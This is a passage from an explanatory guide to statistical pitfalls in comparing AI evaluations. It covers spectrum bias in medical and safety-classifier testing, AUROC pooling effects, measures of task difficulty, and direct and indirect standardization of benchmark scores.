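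Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why the exceptions are common. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes, for example, if their true fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per liter, but any test measures glucose with some error. A small error can give someone just above the cutoff a negative result, while someone far above it will still test positive. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many of the people tested are close to the cutoff.

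The researchers ran two simulations of such a test. In one, the true values formed a single bell curve, and the researchers made the disease more common by shifting the whole curve upward. This put a larger share of the sick people well above the cutoff and a larger share of the healthy people just below it. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, and each varied by about 30% over the range of base rates they tried.

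In the other simulation, the true values formed two humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly sick, with few people in between. This resembles a case-control study. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single curve at the same base rate. By the precision formula, a positive result would be right 96% of the time with two humps and 81% of the time with one curve.

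Usher-Smith and colleagues give a pregnancy test as another example. It would look better at an antenatal clinic, where women are either definitely pregnant or very likely not (because they came with a pregnant friend or relative), than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

The family doctor example shows how much a base-rate correction can miss. In the hospital study, which compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic, a positive result would be right about 96% of the time. Correcting for the doctor's base rate lowers this to 78%, which is still far above the 50% from the general-population study, where infected and uninfected people are harder to tell apart.

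The company's classifier could lose accuracy in the same way. Suppose its results depend on the kind of request:

| Kind of request | Classifier is right on | Share in the company's test | Share among real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, blatant | 98% | 80% of harmful | 40% of harmful |
| Harmful, borderline | 58% | 20% of harmful | 60% of harmful |
| Harmless, ordinary | 99% | 90% of harmless | 60% of harmless |
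| Harmless, suspicious-looking | 59% | 10% of harmless | 40% of harmless |

In the company's test, the classifier has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as before. Among real users, its sensitivity is 74% and its specificity is 83%. If 1% of requests are harmful, correcting only for the base rate gives a precision of 15.4%. Also accounting for the mix of requests real users send, the precision would be 4.2%.

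Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured this effect for Covid antibody tests in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They used blood samples from 856 residents of a German town and weighted the results to represent a larger random sample of its population. To decide who truly had protective antibodies, they measured how well each person's blood blocked the virus and counted values of 20 or more as positive. They then removed the 241 people with values between 1 and 100 and repeated the calculations with only the clear-cut cases.

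| Antibody test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear-cut cases only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| University laboratory's own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Specificity rose by less than half a point for each of these tests. The researchers fixed the cutoffs for removal in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they didn't search for a dramatic result. Without the unclear cases, the results closely matched the manufacturers' claims. The difference between the best and worst test shrank from 12 points to 4, and the two Roche tests swapped places, though a half-point difference is well within the margin of error. Using clear-cut cases therefore makes every test look better and makes weaker tests harder to tell from stronger ones.

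### Evidence from thousands of medical studies

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that checked how widely this happens by comparing studies of the same test at different base rates. In about a third of the review's 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with the base rate. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for every percentage point the base rate rose, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern.

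Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by base rate. Tests in the highest group had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a sick person and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy one, compared with tests in the lowest group. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest group would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest. The two middle groups fell in between, in order, on both measures.

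This matches the single-curve simulation and the smear tests in the previous section, which had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in referral clinics than in routine screening. The earlier review was much smaller, which may be why it missed the trend in sensitivity.

The base rate itself can't be the cause, since adding sick people to a study doesn't change a healthy person's test result. Murad and colleagues suggest that it stands in for severity, because specialist clinics see a higher proportion of people with the disease, and their cases are more severe. Other possible explanations are that the reference diagnosis is wrong in some studies or that researchers use different cutoffs for a positive result. Murad and colleagues couldn't separate these causes with the available data. Only 14 of the 92 reviews that contained the meta-analyses discussed spectrum effects.

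A large difference in base rate between medical studies is a sign that their patients probably differ in other ways. It is a weaker sign for AI test sets because developers often choose the base rate themselves. Murad and colleagues left out case-control studies for the same reason. Two sets of requests may both be half harmful, yet one may contain only blatant examples and the other mostly borderline ones, so the analyst has to look at the cases.

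### Safety classifiers on real requests

Studies have found that language-model safety classifiers wrongly flag hard harmless prompts much more often than easy ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a classifier called HERALD on top of four language models. For all four, its specificity was 100% on code and grade-school math problems, but between 94% and 97% on a set of general instructions. With the Mistral model, HERALD wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% of prompts across seven sets of harmless prompts, but 6.1% of the general instructions. The paper puts the average first, but a company whose users mostly send general instructions should expect a false-alarm rate about four times that average.

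Shire and Kim found a much larger gap. Their strongest detector blocked about 1% of harmless prompts in the main test, but 31% of the 872 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar topics that they collected from public datasets. One simpler detector gave a high attack score to a request for help writing instructions that would resist attacks.

Changing the threshold didn't solve this. The strongest detector still blocked at least 23% of the security-related prompts on average at any threshold that kept its F1 on the main test at 0.95 or higher. About a third of all the difficult harmless prompts received scores of 0.9 or higher, far from the detector's borderline range. A classifier may therefore misclassify with high confidence a case that a person would call borderline.

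The researchers then added 419 difficult harmless prompts to the training data. The false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on 600 similar test prompts they had written, but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public datasets. Developers who test only on difficult cases they wrote themselves could conclude that they had fixed the problem. Shire and Kim warn that neither set gives the false-alarm rate to expect in use, which depends on how often users write about security.

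Using easy harmless prompts also affects where developers set the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One recent detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. The small size of the curated set (200 prompts) didn't explain this, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts kept the rate closer to 5%.

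When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real prompts, the false alarm rate fell to about 5%, but fewer attacks were caught. On one model, the average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on a threshold that would have flagged about a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

Harmful requests also range from blatant to borderline, much as diseases range from late to early stages. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of safety classifiers across many policy areas, found that the classifiers resisted attacks better in high-severity categories than in low-severity ones and often missed unsafe intent in nuanced cases. A test set full of severe examples therefore tends to overstate sensitivity.

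### Easy negatives and AUROC

AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate, but it still depends on how clear-cut the cases are. It compares a random positive case with a random negative one, so it stays the same if you double the number of negatives of the same kind, but rises if you replace difficult negatives with easy ones.

Suppose a classifier scores a harmful request higher than an ordinary harmless one in 99% of comparisons, but higher than a suspicious-looking harmless one in only 70%. If half of the harmless requests in a test look suspicious, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.845. If the developer adds ordinary harmless requests until only 5% look suspicious, the AUROC rises to 0.976, even though the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from suspicious-looking harmless ones.

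The mix of positives matters in the same way. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), on detectors of false statements by language models, divides these statements into two kinds and compares each with the same set of correct answers. A detector's overall AUROC is then the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. The shares of the two kinds vary a lot between language models, so a detector can appear to work better on one model than on another even if it handles each kind equally well on both.

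A detector can also have a high AUROC but catch very few attacks. In the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on one kind of attack but caught only 0.2% of them when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The attacks generally scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. AUROC includes comparisons with all the harmless prompts, most of which are easy to outscore, but under a strict limit on false alarms, a detector catches only attacks that score above nearly all of them. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless prompts, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.962 caught an average of only 17% of attacks.

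Counting only the thresholds that flag few harmless prompts can change which detector looks best. Of Shire and Kim's two strongest detectors, one had a slightly higher AUROC (0.998 against 0.997). But when they counted only the thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless prompts, that detector scored 0.850 and the other scored 0.937.

### How pooling can raise AUROC

Combining data from several sources can raise AUROC above its value on each source alone. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find breast cancer on X-rays from the United States and the United Kingdom. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the American screening exams, 0.892 on the British ones, and 0.945 on both together.

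The base rate of cancer was 0.9% in the 11,593 American exams, which is the natural rate, and 31.4% in the 1,880 British exams, because that collection contained extra cancer cases. The model had also learned to give British exams higher scores, with or without cancer. The images made this easy to learn, since a separate model could identify an exam's country from them with an AUROC of 0.954.

Most of the cancers in the combined data were British and most of the healthy exams were American. When AUROC compares a random cancer with a random healthy exam, the pair therefore usually spans the two countries. The counts of exams determine how often each kind of pair occurs, and the AUROC for pairs across countries follows approximately from the study's other results:

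| Cancer exam from | Healthy exam from | Share of all pairs | AUROC for these pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | United States | 13% | 0.838 |
| United Kingdom | United Kingdom | 9% | 0.892 |
| United Kingdom | United States | 77% | about 0.98 |
| United States | United Kingdom | 1% | about 0.61 |

In 77% of pairs, the model could do well partly by recognizing the country, and this counted against it in only 1%. Recognizing the country would not help any hospital, because doctors at an American clinic need to tell American patients with cancer from American patients without it.

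Tsue and colleagues derived a formula for a simplified case in which both sites have the same AUROC and scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

pooled AUROC − site AUROC = *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) × [Φ((*a* + *m*)/√2) − Φ(*a*/√2)] + *p*₀(1 − *p*₁) × [Φ((*a* − *m*)/√2) − Φ(*a*/√2)]

Here *a* is the distance between the average scores of positive and negative cases within a site, and *m* is how much higher all scores are at the second site. *p*₁ is the share of positives that come from the second site, and *p*₀ is the share of negatives that do. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

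Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 at each site (so *a* = 1.19) and scores run 1.13 higher at the second site. If the second site supplies 85% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the pooled AUROC is 0.91. If it supplies half of the positives and half of the negatives, the pooled AUROC is 0.77, because the difference in scores between sites now mostly adds noise. So pooling can also make a model look worse than it is at any site.

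A developer who relied on the pooled figure could choose the wrong model. When Tsue and colleagues retrained their model with cancers and healthy exams sampled equally from both countries, its AUROC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, while the pooled AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. They recommend reporting each site's AUROC separately. Giving every site the same base rate, as the chest X-ray researchers did for racial groups, also helps, but it works fully only if scores are about equally high at each site.

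The same problem affects measures of a language model's confidence. Researchers often test whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones by pooling answers to many questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates pairs of correct and wrong answers to the same question from pairs that come from different questions. For one confidence score, AUROC was 0.583 for same-question pairs and 0.801 for different-question pairs. The pooled figure was 0.799 because 99% of pairs came from different questions. The score was fairly good at telling easy questions from hard ones, but only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling which of several attempts at a question was right.

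*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of comparisons within problems and comparisons between problems. If a model attempts each problem only once, there are no within-problem pairs, so the pooled AUROC can't show whether a score distinguishes good attempts from bad ones on the same problem. A score based only on the question could still do well. For similar reasons, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) doesn't use pooled AUROC as a headline result, and notes that pooling can reverse the order of two methods.

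Whether the between-question part counts as an error depends on the claim. A company that wants to send difficult questions to a human expert can use a score that separates difficult questions from easy ones. To choose the best of ten attempts at one question, the company needs the AUROC within questions.

### The order of checks

Base rates and guessing floors come first because correcting for them takes only arithmetic and published figures. This correction was enough to move the rival classifier ahead of the company's on F1.

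The next step is to find out where the positive and negative cases came from. Suppose all the harmless requests in the rival's test were coding and math questions, like those on which HERALD made no mistakes. The rival's 98% specificity would then be no evidence that it handles general requests better than the company's classifier does.

If so, the analyst should run both classifiers, with their thresholds unchanged, on the same sample of harmless requests from real users and the same sample of harmful requests, including borderline ones. If the rival's specificity dropped to 90% while the company's stayed at 95%, and neither sensitivity changed, the ranking would reverse again, with the rival's precision at 8.5% and the company's at 15.4% for a base rate of 1%.

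The last check is AUROC, which an analyst should calculate separately for each data source before looking at any pooled value. If the pooled value is higher than the separate ones, the analyst should compare the sources' base rates and average scores. If neither the cases nor results by source are available, the base-rate correction is still worth making, but the corrected ranking holds only if the cases in the two test sets were equally clear-cut.

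## Measuring how hard the tasks are

Adjusting for difficulty requires a label or a number for every task in both sets. The invented examples so far came with labels, but in practice an analyst has to obtain them. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts difficulty measures by whether they come from people or models and whether they depend on what the model has to do. A question's length, for example, is the same whether a model has to answer the question or translate it.

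### Human completion time

Task difficulty can be measured by the time a skilled person needs, which has a natural unit and doesn't depend on any AI model. Among software tasks, it also predicts fairly well which are hard for models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² = 0.80). METR expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

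*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared the time humans take on tasks with difficulty estimated from models' results. The R² was 0.81 on METR's tasks but only 0.45 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. METR's tasks take from seconds to many hours, and this wide range makes a high R² easier to reach. Among tasks that all take between 30 minutes and two hours, human time would probably predict models' success less well.

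Outside software, the time a task takes a person is a weaker guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. But of those that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person easily closes a moving pop-up window, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots misses it because the window has moved since the last screenshot.

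Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output from workers with experience in the relevant jobs. Success fell clearly with task length in only about a quarter of job families. In the others, adjusting for time might change almost nothing, even if one set of tasks were much harder than the other. (The workers also supplied the task times, and errors in those would make the relationship look weaker than it is.)

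Timing people is expensive, and the result depends on who does the task and how researchers calculate the time. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) noted that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired. Averaging several people's times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the estimates about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed attempts, and its estimates would rise if it counted them as evidence that a task takes longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people it times know less about the task's background than someone who does such work every day, so its times are probably too long for an expert. If one benchmark's developers timed newcomers and another's timed the people who maintain the code, one-hour tasks in the two benchmarks wouldn't be equally hard.

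### Expert ratings and human success rates

Asking experts to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard is much cheaper, and their ratings can be consistent. For *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a test of writing formal software specifications, two annotators independently relabeled 50 tasks, and their labels largely agreed (a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But the annotators were close collaborators following the same written criteria, so this mainly shows that people can apply the criteria consistently. It doesn't show that the criteria capture what is hard for a model.

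Difficulty labels often don't match how hard the questions are for models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labeled by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of the models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers did gradually worse as trivia questions went from beginner to expert level, but on the topics models knew least about, they stayed close to random guessing at every level.

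Difficulty ratings become unreliable when the raters can't solve the tasks themselves. A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, or because it is badly specified or impossible. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that only someone who can solve the problem, or come close, can tell which.

Language models can also rate difficulty, though not very well so far. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's ratings correlated at only 0.34 with how hard the questions were for students, and the older GPT-4.1 did better, at 0.44. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) used a model to estimate how long people would take to solve 1,000 programming-contest problems, and its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the times of the five fastest solvers. That is good enough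 to separate simple problems from complicated ones, but any finer grouping would contain a lot of error.

The share of people who solve a task measures its difficulty more directly than an opinion does. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers were right. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people had missed, and its success rate rose with each group to 47% of those that all three had solved. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed, so difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for that model. Three answers per puzzle is also a very small sample. Three people have a one-in-eight chance of all missing a puzzle that half of all people can solve.

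### The price of the work

Freelance jobs often have a price on record. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked professionals what each of 240 projects had cost and how long it had taken, and used both to describe the benchmark's difficulty. The median cost was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours.

Price has a poor record as a measure of difficulty. METR's January post cites OpenAI's finding that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. The post's author expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and doesn't know why it wasn't. One possible reason is that a fixed price covers several things at once, which *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) lists as the amount of labor, the scope of the project and the value of the result. A $200 job could be ten hours of routine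 data entry or two hours of specialist work. Prices also vary between trades and countries, so they are an especially risky measure of difficulty when the two sets of tasks come from different markets.

### The results of other models

An analyst can also run a panel of other models on every task and count how many fail. This measures difficulty for models directly and costs little. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a test of knowledge about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, does this with 12 models that were not used to build the test. It describes the count as a "panel-dependent calibration signal", because models may also miss a question that is ambiguous or on which medical sources disagree.

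The panel of models used to measure difficulty must exclude the model under test. Suppose five models answer the same questions, and each model has a 50% chance of getting any question right. The analyst labels a question hard if at most two of the five models solve it. By luck alone, about half of the questions will get that label. Each model will have solved about 31% of the "hard" questions and 69% of the "easy" ones, although all the questions are equally hard. If the labels come from only four of the models, the fifth will solve about 50% of both groups, as it should. Including the tested model also hides real differences, because a model that does badly on one set of tasks makes that set look harder.

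Raw success rates mislead when different models attempted different tasks, since a task that only strong models tried will look easy. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, about half of the possible model-task pairs had a result. Their item response estimates of task length were within a factor of two of the actual human time for 92% of the Cybench tasks, while estimates from raw success rates were far too short. The difficulty ranking also changed little when they discarded half of the results and re-estimated it, correlating at 0.97 with the original.

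No method of this kind can estimate how hard a task is if every model fails it. The results show only that the task is harder than any the panel can solve. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis. Doing the same on a new benchmark that most models fail could remove many of the tasks that matter most.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They then tested the estimates on the Qwen3 models, which they had left out. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the estimates carry over to at least one new family of models. But they had little or no relation to most human measures of difficulty, including school grade and expert rating. The same question can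 therefore fall into different strata depending on whether difficulty is based on human measures or model results.

### Features of the text

An analyst can easily measure a question's length or the rarity of its words before running any model, and can define these features the same way in both sets of tasks. But they are usually poor predictors of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that longer answers went with harder questions in the math benchmark MATH (a correlation of 0.56) but with slightly easier ones in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (−0.28).

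*Benchmark Transparency* (Kovatchev and Lease, 2024) measured how much different features of test questions affect a model's score. Kovatchev and Lease sorted the questions of two language benchmarks by one feature at a time, divided them into ten test sets, and compared models' F1 scores across the sets. On the reading test SQuAD, the standard deviation of scores was 12.5 points when questions were sorted by a model-based measure of difficulty. It was 1.8 points when they were sorted by length, barely more than the 1.2 points for random sets. Two test sets with the same average length could therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

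*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) looks for text features that do better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, such as college biology and business ethics. Paquin and Jain used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 models. To check the estimates, they split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties again from each group. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99, so the choice of 500 from these models hardly matters.

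They then tried to predict the difficulties from nine features of each question's text, including the depth of its reasoning, the rarity of its words and the share of words that are names. Together, the nine features explained 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. A text encoder, which turns the whole question and its answer options into a list of numbers, explained about 13%. The question's subject alone explained slightly more than the encoder. An analyst who matched two sets of MMLU questions on all nine features would therefore leave nearly all the variation in difficulty uncontrolled.

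The audit also shows that the total score tracks skill outside science, technology, engineering and math (STEM) more closely than skill in STEM, because 78% of the questions are non-STEM. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 on the STEM questions.

Part of that difference comes from the smaller number of STEM questions, because a random set of the same number of questions displaced about 7 of the 50 models. Random groups of 19 subjects, as many as there are in STEM, displaced about 11 on average, roughly the same as the STEM group. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. That seems too strong, because models' STEM and non-STEM abilities correlated at 0.965.

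Paquin and Jain's treatment of sample size is more useful for comparisons. Questions on one subject share a topic, sources, authors and a format, so a hundred more questions on college biology add much less information than a hundred on new subjects. They therefore put MMLU's effective sample size closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. This weakened one of their main results, that text features relate to difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM subjects. The evidence looked overwhelming when they treated every question as independent, but in their strictest test that accounted for subjects, chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Anyone who estimates how difficulty varies across MMLU should also calculate the margin of error from subjects.

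### Circularity

Difficulty estimates depend on which models were used to make them. The estimates from Paquin and Jain's two halves agreed almost perfectly, partly because both halves were random samples of the same set of models. When Paquin and Jain instead compared estimates from 99 early models with estimates from 606 recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.83. They also found that, among models with the same overall ability, between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for the Mixtral, Solar or Yi models than for the Llama models.

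Suppose every model in a panel is bad at counting letters. The panel labels counting questions as hard, along with questions that require long reasoning. Half of the "hard" questions in set A involve counting, while all of those in set B involve reasoning. A new model that can count solves 90% of the counting questions and 40% of the reasoning questions. It will score 65% on set A's hard questions and 40% on set B's, and adjusting for the panel's labels won't remove the 25-point gap. The gap reflects the mix of questions rather than the model's ability, since the model is equally good at each kind of question in both sets.

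If the tested model shares the panel's weakness, the error is in the opposite direction. The adjustment then counts the weakness as task difficulty rather than against the model, as in the example of the translated questions.

Leaving out only the tested model may not be enough to prevent this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the best models is therefore probably less varied than it looks.

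Shared errors don't prove a shared weakness, because some wrong answers may be tempting to anyone. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated quantities, and their errors on each question correlated at about 0.65, by measures that extreme values don't distort. Similar training text could explain this correlation, but so could the questions themselves. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause.

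Comparing models with people can help separate these explanations. On a set of word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models' results correlated with one another at 0.46 on average, and with difficulty for people at 0.28 to 0.42. The gap may mean that models share some difficulties people don't have. The evidence is weak, though, because the first correlation compares whole puzzles and the second compares single words, which are noisier.

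Even a few wrong answer keys can distort scores on the hardest questions. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer loses a point. Paquin and Jain found that MMLU questions flagged as faulty came out much harder than the rest. Other researchers had rechecked 5,984 of the questions and flagged about 6%. The hardest stratum will therefore contain a disproportionate share of faulty questions, so it is worth reading through before comparing scores on it.

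### What a noisy measure leaves behind

A difficulty measure can be right on average and still adjust scores badly. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. It scores 80% on set A, which has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and 60% on set B, which has 40 easy and 60 hard. The whole 20-point gap comes from the mix of tasks. If every task's difficulty is labeled correctly, reweighting both sets to half easy and half hard gives 65% for each.

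Now suppose the labels are wrong for one task in five, at random:

| | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled easy | 64 easy, 4 hard: model solves 87.1% | 32 easy, 12 hard: model solves 76.4% |
| Labeled hard | 16 easy, 16 hard: model solves 65.0% | 8 easy, 48 hard: model solves 47.1% |
| Score with half of each label | 76.0% | 61.8% |

The adjusted gap is still 14.3 points, so adjusting with labels that are 80% correct has removed less than a third of the confounding. With 90% correct labels, 8.9 points would remain. Confounding remains because set B has more hard tasks, so a larger share of its tasks labeled "easy" are actually hard. Testing more tasks with the same labeling error rate would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

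Real measures can be at least this noisy. In a March post, METR (2026) compared different people's times on the same tasks. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. When nobody had completed a task and a researcher had to guess its length, 80% of guesses fell within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at one hour based on one attempt could easily take 20 minutes or three hours.

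Averaging reduces the error, and under METR's noise model the geometric mean of four people's times would usually be accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. But long tasks are the most expensive to repeat, and most of METR's longer tasks have no human times. The longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are usually due in part to the noise.

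METR tried to correct for noise in the task times with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). The analyst adds more noise to the times, records how the result shifts, and extends that trend back to zero noise. This suggested that the task length at which the strongest models succeed half the time should be about 30% shorter, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction is therefore most useful for showing how far the result might move.

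### Choosing a measure

A good rule is to choose the difficulty measure before seeing the results, keep it independent of the model under test, and check that it means the same thing in both task populations.

Choosing the difficulty measure early matters because an analyst who tries several, such as human time, expert ratings and two panels of models, can probably find one that favors a preferred model. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* found that its difficulty labels did not match the models' results, reported the mismatch as a limitation and kept the labels unchanged.

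Human measures of difficulty are the safest choice for independence. If difficulty has to be estimated from a panel of models, the panel should exclude every model in the comparison and, where possible, other models from the same developers. Every panel model should attempt every task in both sets.

To check whether a difficulty label means the same thing in both sets, the analyst can run several other models on both and compare their success rates within each label. In the table above, success rates of 87% and 76% on "easy" tasks would show that the "easy" tasks in one set were harder than those in the other. If the sets cover different fields, however, the models may just be weaker in one field. In that case, experts can rate the difficulty of a shuffled sample of tasks from both sets without knowing which set each task came from.

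For two sets of similar software tasks, the time humans take is usually the best measure of difficulty, if the same kind of people did both sets under the same instructions. For two sets of exam questions, the results of a varied panel of models usually predict success better than grade levels or expert labels. Price and text features are a last resort. When two measures pass all three tests, the analyst should name one as the main measure in advance and also report the result using the other. If a model leads by five points after adjusting for human time but trails by one after adjusting for the panel's results, the data don't show which model is better.

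## Adjusting with strata, matching and weights

Once every task has a difficulty label, an analyst can estimate what two scores would have been on the same mix of tasks. Suppose a developer tests one model in two domains and labels difficulty the same way in both:

| Stratum | Success in domain A | Success in domain B | Share of A's tasks | Share of B's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 88% | 60% | 20% |
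| Medium | 70% | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| Hard | 40% | 30% | 15% | 45% |

The model scores 77.5% in domain A and 52.1% in domain B, a raw gap of 25.4 points. No stratum has a gap larger than 10 points, so much of the raw gap must come from the domains' different mixes of strata.

### Direct standardization

Direct standardization applies both domains' success rates to one common mix, called the *standard mix*:

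1. Sort the tasks from both domains into the same strata.
2. Calculate each domain's success rate in every stratum.
3. Choose a standard mix, ideally that of the target population.
4. Multiply each success rate by the stratum's share of the standard mix, and add up the results for each domain.

The average of the two mixes is 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard. On that mix, domain A's score is 0.40 × 90 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.30 × 40 = 69.0% and domain B's is 62.2%. Other standard mixes give other gaps:

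| Standard mix | Domain A | Domain B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's mix | 77.5% | 72.3% | 5.2 points |
| Average of the two | 69.0% | 62.2% | 6.8 points |
| B's mix | 60.5% | 52.1% | 8.4 points |

All three gaps are correct for their own mix. The model does 2 points worse in domain B on easy tasks and 10 points worse on the rest, so the gap grows as easy tasks become rarer but stays between 2 and 10 points for any standard mix. If the analyst doesn't know the target population's mix, the average is a reasonable default, but it's best to choose the mix before seeing the results.

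Standardizing doesn't remove random error. The squared standard error of a standardized score is the sum, over strata, of (standard share)² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*, where *r* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks in the stratum. With 100 tasks in each domain, the 6.8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 1,000 tasks in each, the margin is about 4 points.

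### Splitting the gap

The same figures show how much of the raw gap comes from the mix. The Kitagawa decomposition, named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, splits the gap into two sums over strata:

mix part = sum of (A's share − B's share) × (average of the two success rates)

rate part = sum of (A's success rate − B's success rate) × (average of the two shares)

The mix part is 0.40 × 89 − 0.10 × 65 − 0.30 × 35 = 18.6 points. The rate part is 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 10 = 6.8 points, the same as the gap on the average mix. They add up to the raw gap of 25.4 points, so about three-quarters of it comes from domain B's harder tasks.

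Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice about whether to change the mix or the success rates first. If an analyst changes the mix first, keeping A's success rates, the mix accounts for 17.0 points and the rates for 8.4. If the analyst changes the rates first, the mix accounts for 20.2 points and the rates for 5.2. The Kitagawa figures are halfway between these results.

The rate part can also be divided by stratum, with 0.8 points coming from easy tasks, 3.0 from medium and 3.0 from hard. A developer who wants to close the gap should therefore start with the medium and hard tasks. The mix part is less useful to divide this way, because a larger share of easy tasks always means a smaller share of medium or hard ones.

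### Indirect standardization

Sometimes a developer publishes domain B's overall score and mix of tasks but no success rates by stratum, or the strata are too small for their rates to be reliable. Indirect standardization works in both cases because it doesn't need B's rates by stratum. The analyst applies A's success rates to B's mix to get the expected score, which is what the model would score in B if it did as well in each stratum as it did in A. Here the expected score is 60.5%, as shown in the table of standard mixes.

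The observed score is 52.1%, which is 86% of the expected score and 8.4 points below it. This gap matches the direct result on B's mix because both calculations compare the same two numbers.

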